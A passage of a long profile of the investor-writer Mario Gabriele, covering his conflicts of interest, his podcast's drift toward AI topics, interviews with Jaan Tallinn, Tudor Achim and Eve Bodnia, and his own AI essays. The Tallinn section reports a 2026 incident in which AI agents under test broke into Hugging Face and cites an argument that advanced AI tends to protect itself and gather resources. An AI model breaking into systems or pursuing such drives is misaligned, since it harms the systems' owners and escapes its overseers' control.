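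Gabriele's view of stories is an odd match for Hummingbird's. He started his fund on the belief that stories are the most underrated force in business, and he still calls them more durable and magnetic than anything else people can come up with. Van den Brande told him in 2023 that he was "very worried about narratives", because a person who collects enough of them about himself turns into a cartoon. Hummingbird also doubts that venture capitalists add much to the companies they back, whereas Generalist Capital pitched itself to founders on what Gabriele would add.

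### Conflicts of interest

Gabriele writes about companies and investors while some of them pay him, back his fund or employ him. The clearest case is the partner piece, a profile written through The Generalist's commercial partner program. By 2022 he had worked this way with Levels, the security start-up Vanta, the crypto data company Dune and at least four others. He read their internal documents, spent hours with founders and staff, and interviewed their investors and customers. The fund announcement in The Generalist describes this work in detail but doesn't state the price or whether a company could change the text.

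His defense is that he learns more this way. He says the work taught him how much a story can do for a company, and that the energy he got from founders strengthened his wish to start a fund. This is a reasonable defense of the research, since few outside writers see internal documents, but a weaker defense of the articles. He wrote that the work makes you feel "on the inside rather than the outside", and that he wanted all these companies to win. That attitude is fine for an investor, but readers who want to know what is wrong with Vanta will probably need other sources.

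Gabriele has other overlapping ties. Levels was both the subject of a partner piece and one of his angel investments. He profiled Multicoin Capital and Union Square Ventures, and partners from both firms then invested in his fund. Brex, whose co-founder Dubugras is one of his limited partners, sponsored a podcast episode on April 14, 2026. Gabriele disclosed the sponsorship with a thank-you and a link in the episode notes. None of this is improper in itself. Technology investors often invest in each other's funds, and a limited partner gains little from a favorable article unless it is about a company he partly owns. Most of these ties are on record because Gabriele published them.

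Gabriele also hoped to let members of his community invest alongside the fund, probably through SPVs for later-stage companies. This could create a more serious conflict of interest than a sponsor's logo does. If he wrote about a company while offering his readers shares in it, a favorable article could help sell those shares.

The Generalist's fund announcement and Hummingbird profile both carry the newsletter's standard notice that its work "may feature entities in which Generalist Capital, LLC or the author has invested". Readers can't tell from this whether Gabriele owns part of the company in a particular article. The notice also covers only his investments, not money from his limited partners, sponsors or employer. A sentence at the top of each article naming the actual tie would be more informative.

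The Hummingbird profile looks worse now than it did in 2023. YesPress calls it "awkward-in-retrospect", though it doesn't allege anything improper. Even by YesPress's dates, Gabriele had no role at the firm until more than a year after the profile, and he had told readers about his failed pitch to Nomads. Forbes later examined the firm and was also impressed. His role at Hummingbird is a bigger problem for his future writing. A partner there needs ambitious founders to take his calls and talk openly about their lives, and a harsh article about one of them could make the others more guarded.

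## The podcast and his writing on AI, from recordings and texts

Through his podcast, Gabriele regularly meets the kind of founders and investors he needs to know as a partner at Hummingbird. He announced the show in The Generalist the day before the first episode, an interview with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It began in the spring of 2025. The announcement describes the Brazilian nun Inah Canabarro Lucas as the oldest person alive, and she died on April 30, so the first episode came out by the start of May. The newsletter already had audio versions of its articles on Spotify and Apple Podcasts, so recordings from before 2025 belong to that feed.

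In the announcement, Gabriele began with a saying usually credited to the novelist William Gibson, that the future is already here but isn't evenly distributed. He argued that the best way to predict the future is to find the pocket where it already exists and extrapolate. His examples included robots that fold clothes, people living with organs from genetically modified animals, and brain-computer interfaces for browsing the web. This is a decent way to find interesting guests but a less reliable way to predict the future, because many pockets never spread, including the one made up of people who bought Gabriele's digital foxes in 2021.

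Five of the nine guests he announced were venture investors, who tend to see new technology early and often own part of the companies they describe.

A typical episode covers the guest's early life and then the company, and ends with "final meditations", a name that recalls Modern Meditations, Gabriele's older newsletter interview series. He likes to ask for a book recommendation, and with some guests he also discusses what they are best at and what they have been wrong about. A firm called Penname handles production and marketing. In early 2026 the sponsors varied by episode and included Brex, the meeting app Granola, the identity verification company Persona, and the workplace software makers Guru and Rippling. The notes to the five episodes from late September to mid-November list no sponsors but still include an address for potential sponsors.

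Gabriele promised 60 minutes a week. By November 17, 2026, he had released 54 episodes, about one every eleven days, and the last two gaps between episodes were two weeks each. Episode length has moved closer to 60 minutes, from an average of 76 across six episodes in early 2026 to 61 across the five from the autumn.

### How much of the show is about AI

The notes Gabriele published with seven consecutive episodes from the winter and five from the autumn show a sharp change of subject.

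| Date | Guest | Subject | Mainly about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | Aydin Senkut | Venture capital | No |
| January 13, 2026 | Carl Pei | Smartphones | No |
| January 20 | Ben Nowack | Satellites that reflect sunlight | No |
| February 3 | Scott Nolan | Uranium enrichment | No |
| February 19 | Markus Villig | Ride-hailing | No |
| February 24 | Eve Bodnia | An alternative to language models | Yes |
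| March | Zach Dell | Home batteries and the power grid | No |
| September 29 | Liam Fedus and Dogus Cubuk | AI for making new materials | Yes |
| October 8 | Jaan Tallinn | The risk of extinction from AI | Yes |
| October 20 | Pete Florence | AI for robots | Yes |
| November 3 | Joon Sung Park | AI simulations of people | Yes |
| November 17 | Tuhin Srivastava | Running AI models for customers | Yes |

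AI was the main subject of one of the seven winter episodes and all five autumn episodes. These twelve are less than a quarter of the total, and a run of five could be partly chance. But the change is big enough that the show probably went from a technology podcast that sometimes covered AI at the start of 2026 to something close to an AI podcast by the end. The simplest explanation is that founders and investors had also moved toward AI. Srivastava's Baseten had recently raised $1.5 billion at a $13 billion valuation, and Park's Simile was worth $2 billion.

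Most of these guests are building AI and have good reason to be enthusiastic about it. Tallinn is the exception.

### Jaan Tallinn on extinction and Anthropic

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa. He became interested in the dangers of AI in 2008 after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making advanced AI do what its makers intend. After the two talked for four hours in 2009, Tallinn made his first donation to what became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has since co-founded two organizations concerned with threats to human survival.

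Tallinn wants an immediate moratorium on training the most capable AI models. A moratorium is hard to keep when rival countries suspect each other of cheating, so he proposes hardware-based verification. This generally means building checks into chips so that a government can confirm what another country's data centers are doing without taking its word. He and Gabriele also discussed kill switches and their limits. Tallinn has become somewhat more optimistic about AI risk but still wants the moratorium. In December he told the BBC that AI training should pause, as Dina reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026).

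Gabriele and Tallinn spent about nine minutes on AI's motivations and on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tallinn was less surprised than most people. Gabriele's reading list for the episode includes Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. It also includes a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article whose title attributes the breach to human decisions.

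If OpenAI's staff set up the test badly, better containment might be enough. But if the agents had picked up aims of their own in training, containment only delays the problem, and the case for stopping is much stronger.

Tallinn wants to halt training at AI companies including Anthropic, yet he led Anthropic's first investment round and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. In his defense, he says that his money replaced venture capital and didn't bring Anthropic into existence, that the stake gives him influence, and that the proceeds help pay for safety work. Before investing, he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to collect term sheets (written offers) from other investors. A rival offer would support his first claim by showing that Anthropic could raise the money without him.

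The test is clever, but it leaves out that the investor Tallinn displaced could put the same money into a different AI company, so the total going into AI may have risen anyway. Tallinn's influence is harder to judge from outside. It evidently hasn't been enough to stop the training, though few shareholders could do that.

Gabriele acknowledges the contradiction in his notes, writing that Tallinn invested "despite believing that AI development, if unchecked, could kill us all". He gives Tallinn's reasons and raises no objection to them, though the notes are partly an advertisement for the episode and he may well have been tougher in the conversation. The timestamps suggest he was more interested in what sort of person spends fifteen years warning about extinction than in cross-examining Tallinn. The investments in DeepMind and Anthropic got 6 minutes and 19 seconds, while Tallinn's love of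 dance and his musical influences got 7 minutes and 39 seconds.

Gabriele had already covered a related concern in March, when Vincent Weisser of the AI company Prime Intellect discussed the danger of a single superintelligence.

### Tudor Achim, Eve Bodnia and the use of guesses

Gabriele interviewed Tudor Achim in April 2026. Achim runs Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. He trained as a competitive pianist, dropped out of a doctorate and co-founded a self-driving company before starting Harmonic with Vlad Tenev.

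Harmonic's product, Aristotle, writes its proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, a wrong guess wastes some computing time but can't get into the finished proof. This is why Achim calls hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up, the engine of creativity. The same checking supports reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and being rewarded when they work. Harmonic can give Aristotle problems nobody has solved and still know whether a proof is valid, so it doesn't have to rely on human answers for training data.

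Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but a person or an AI still has to translate the original question into that statement correctly. Discussion of this weak point takes up 70 seconds of the episode.

Gabriele is too generous to Harmonic. He calls Aristotle the world's first AI to produce formally verified outputs, but OpenAI researchers had a language model writing computer-checked proofs in 2020. In his title, he writes that Harmonic "won gold" at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In his notes, he writes more carefully that it reached gold-medal level on the problems, but he gives the date as July 2024, a year too early. He puts Achim's boldest claim, that AI would beat human mathematicians at any specific task within two or three years, at the top of the post, but he quotes it, so it is at least clear that the forecast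 is Achim's.

Seven weeks earlier, Eve Bodnia of Logical Intelligence had told Gabriele nearly the opposite about guessing. She argues that large language models only recognize and recombine patterns in language, and that their structure makes them incapable of real reasoning. Her company is developing energy-based models, which score each possible answer by how badly it breaks the rules of the problem, then search for the answer with the lowest score, or energy. In a public demonstration, her model, Kona, solved one complex reasoning task with about $4 of computing. The company estimated the cost for leading language models at $15,000.

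The ratio of 3,750 to 1 comes from a single task in a demonstration by the company selling the product, so it isn't decisive. Specialized programs often beat general ones by huge margins on problems that suit them. To defend her broader claim, Bodnia would also have to explain why language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad the previous summer. She could reply that they did it by very good pattern matching, but if pattern matching can produce new Olympiad proofs, it is less clear what the models are supposed to lack. Gabriele repeats both the price comparison and the claim about reasoning in his notes, and attributes the second to her.

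The two interviews are more useful together, because Achim's approach suggests that an AI's guesses can be unreliable as long as something reliable checks them. That is a serious answer to Bodnia in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the checking. It helps less in surgical robotics, one of the areas where she thinks probabilistic AI isn't enough.

The episodes with builders spend little time on the dangers of AI. Florence's company makes models that can start to learn a physical task from one demonstration, and "geopolitics, safety, and alignment" together took up 1 minute and 50 seconds of a 65-minute conversation. Simile builds digital copies of real people so that companies can test a price change or a new policy on them. The segment on the ethics of this lasted 74 seconds, and the discussion of Park's interest in art lasted more than seven minutes. Another fifteen minutes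 covered how Simile gathers its data and gains people's trust, which raises some of the same ethical questions.

### What Gabriele has written about AI himself

Gabriele has hosted a man who wants to stop frontier training and several people who depend on its continuing, so his guest list is not a reliable guide to his own opinions. His own writing on AI is mostly older. The Generalist's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists twelve pieces, ten of them from between November 2022 and January 2024. Some are interviews or lists of start-ups chosen by investors, and the best-known essay on the rivalry over ever-larger models, "The Bitter Religion", carries Michael Dempsey's byline.

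The first of Gabriele's own essays on the list, "Endless Media", came out thirteen days after ChatGPT did. In it he described the chatbot as a step towards a world of infinite, customizable content. Gabriele, who also writes fiction, returned to the idea in "Audience of One" (subtitled "Every story is written for you alone"), probably in April 2025.

In *AI and The Burden of Knowledge*, Gabriele (2023) considered machines that gather knowledge people can't follow. He called it "a story of superior intelligence and possible obsolescence". The essay is the most popular piece on the AI page, with 268 likes, and the next most popular has 159. Public, the company of his limited partner Leif Abraham, sponsored the essay.

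The title probably refers to the economist Benjamin Jones, who used "the burden of knowledge" to describe how each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. As a result, researchers start later, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. A machine that can learn a whole field in training avoids most of that burden. Its discoveries could accumulate faster than people can understand them, and human experts would have to choose between trusting the machine and ignoring it.

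Achim's work partly addresses the problem, because a mathematician can rely on a Lean-checked proof without following it. But relying on a result isn't the same as understanding it, and most knowledge doesn't come in a form that a computer can check. Gabriele published the essay in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it is evidence of what worried him then, and he may think differently now.

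He sounded more cheerful when he launched the podcast in 2025. He wrote in The Generalist that people might see as much change in a decade or two as Lucas had seen in 116 years. He told readers to expect to know someone who had moved to Mars, fallen "hopelessly in love with a digital companion", or worked alongside "affable automatons". He added that all of this was already happening "in some fashion", though no one has moved to Mars. The more cheerful tone doesn't prove that he had changed his mind, because an announcement meant to attract listeners was unlikely to dwell on obsolescence.

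The closest thing to a statement on regulation is "Life in a Kingdom of Dangerous Magic", a September 2023 essay in the newsletter about why regulating AI is so difficult. The Generalist lists no author for it, and someone who finds regulation difficult could still support or oppose it. In his notes to the Tallinn episode, Gabriele neither supports nor opposes the moratorium.

Gabriele's later profile, *The Satya Nadella Playbook* (2026), reveals more about founders than about AI. It opens with Silicon Valley's faith in founders, which he calls both its strangeness and its genius. Nadella runs Microsoft but didn't start it, so Gabriele calls him a "re-founder". The label fits Gabriele's move to Hummingbird, which also puts its faith in founders. Srivastava later told him that luck accounts for about 90% of a start-up's success.

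Before he and Gabriele met, Park used Simile's technology to simulate their interview and predict what Gabriele, or someone like him, would ask. Gabriele wrote afterwards that he didn't know how closely he had matched his "facsimile", but wished he did.
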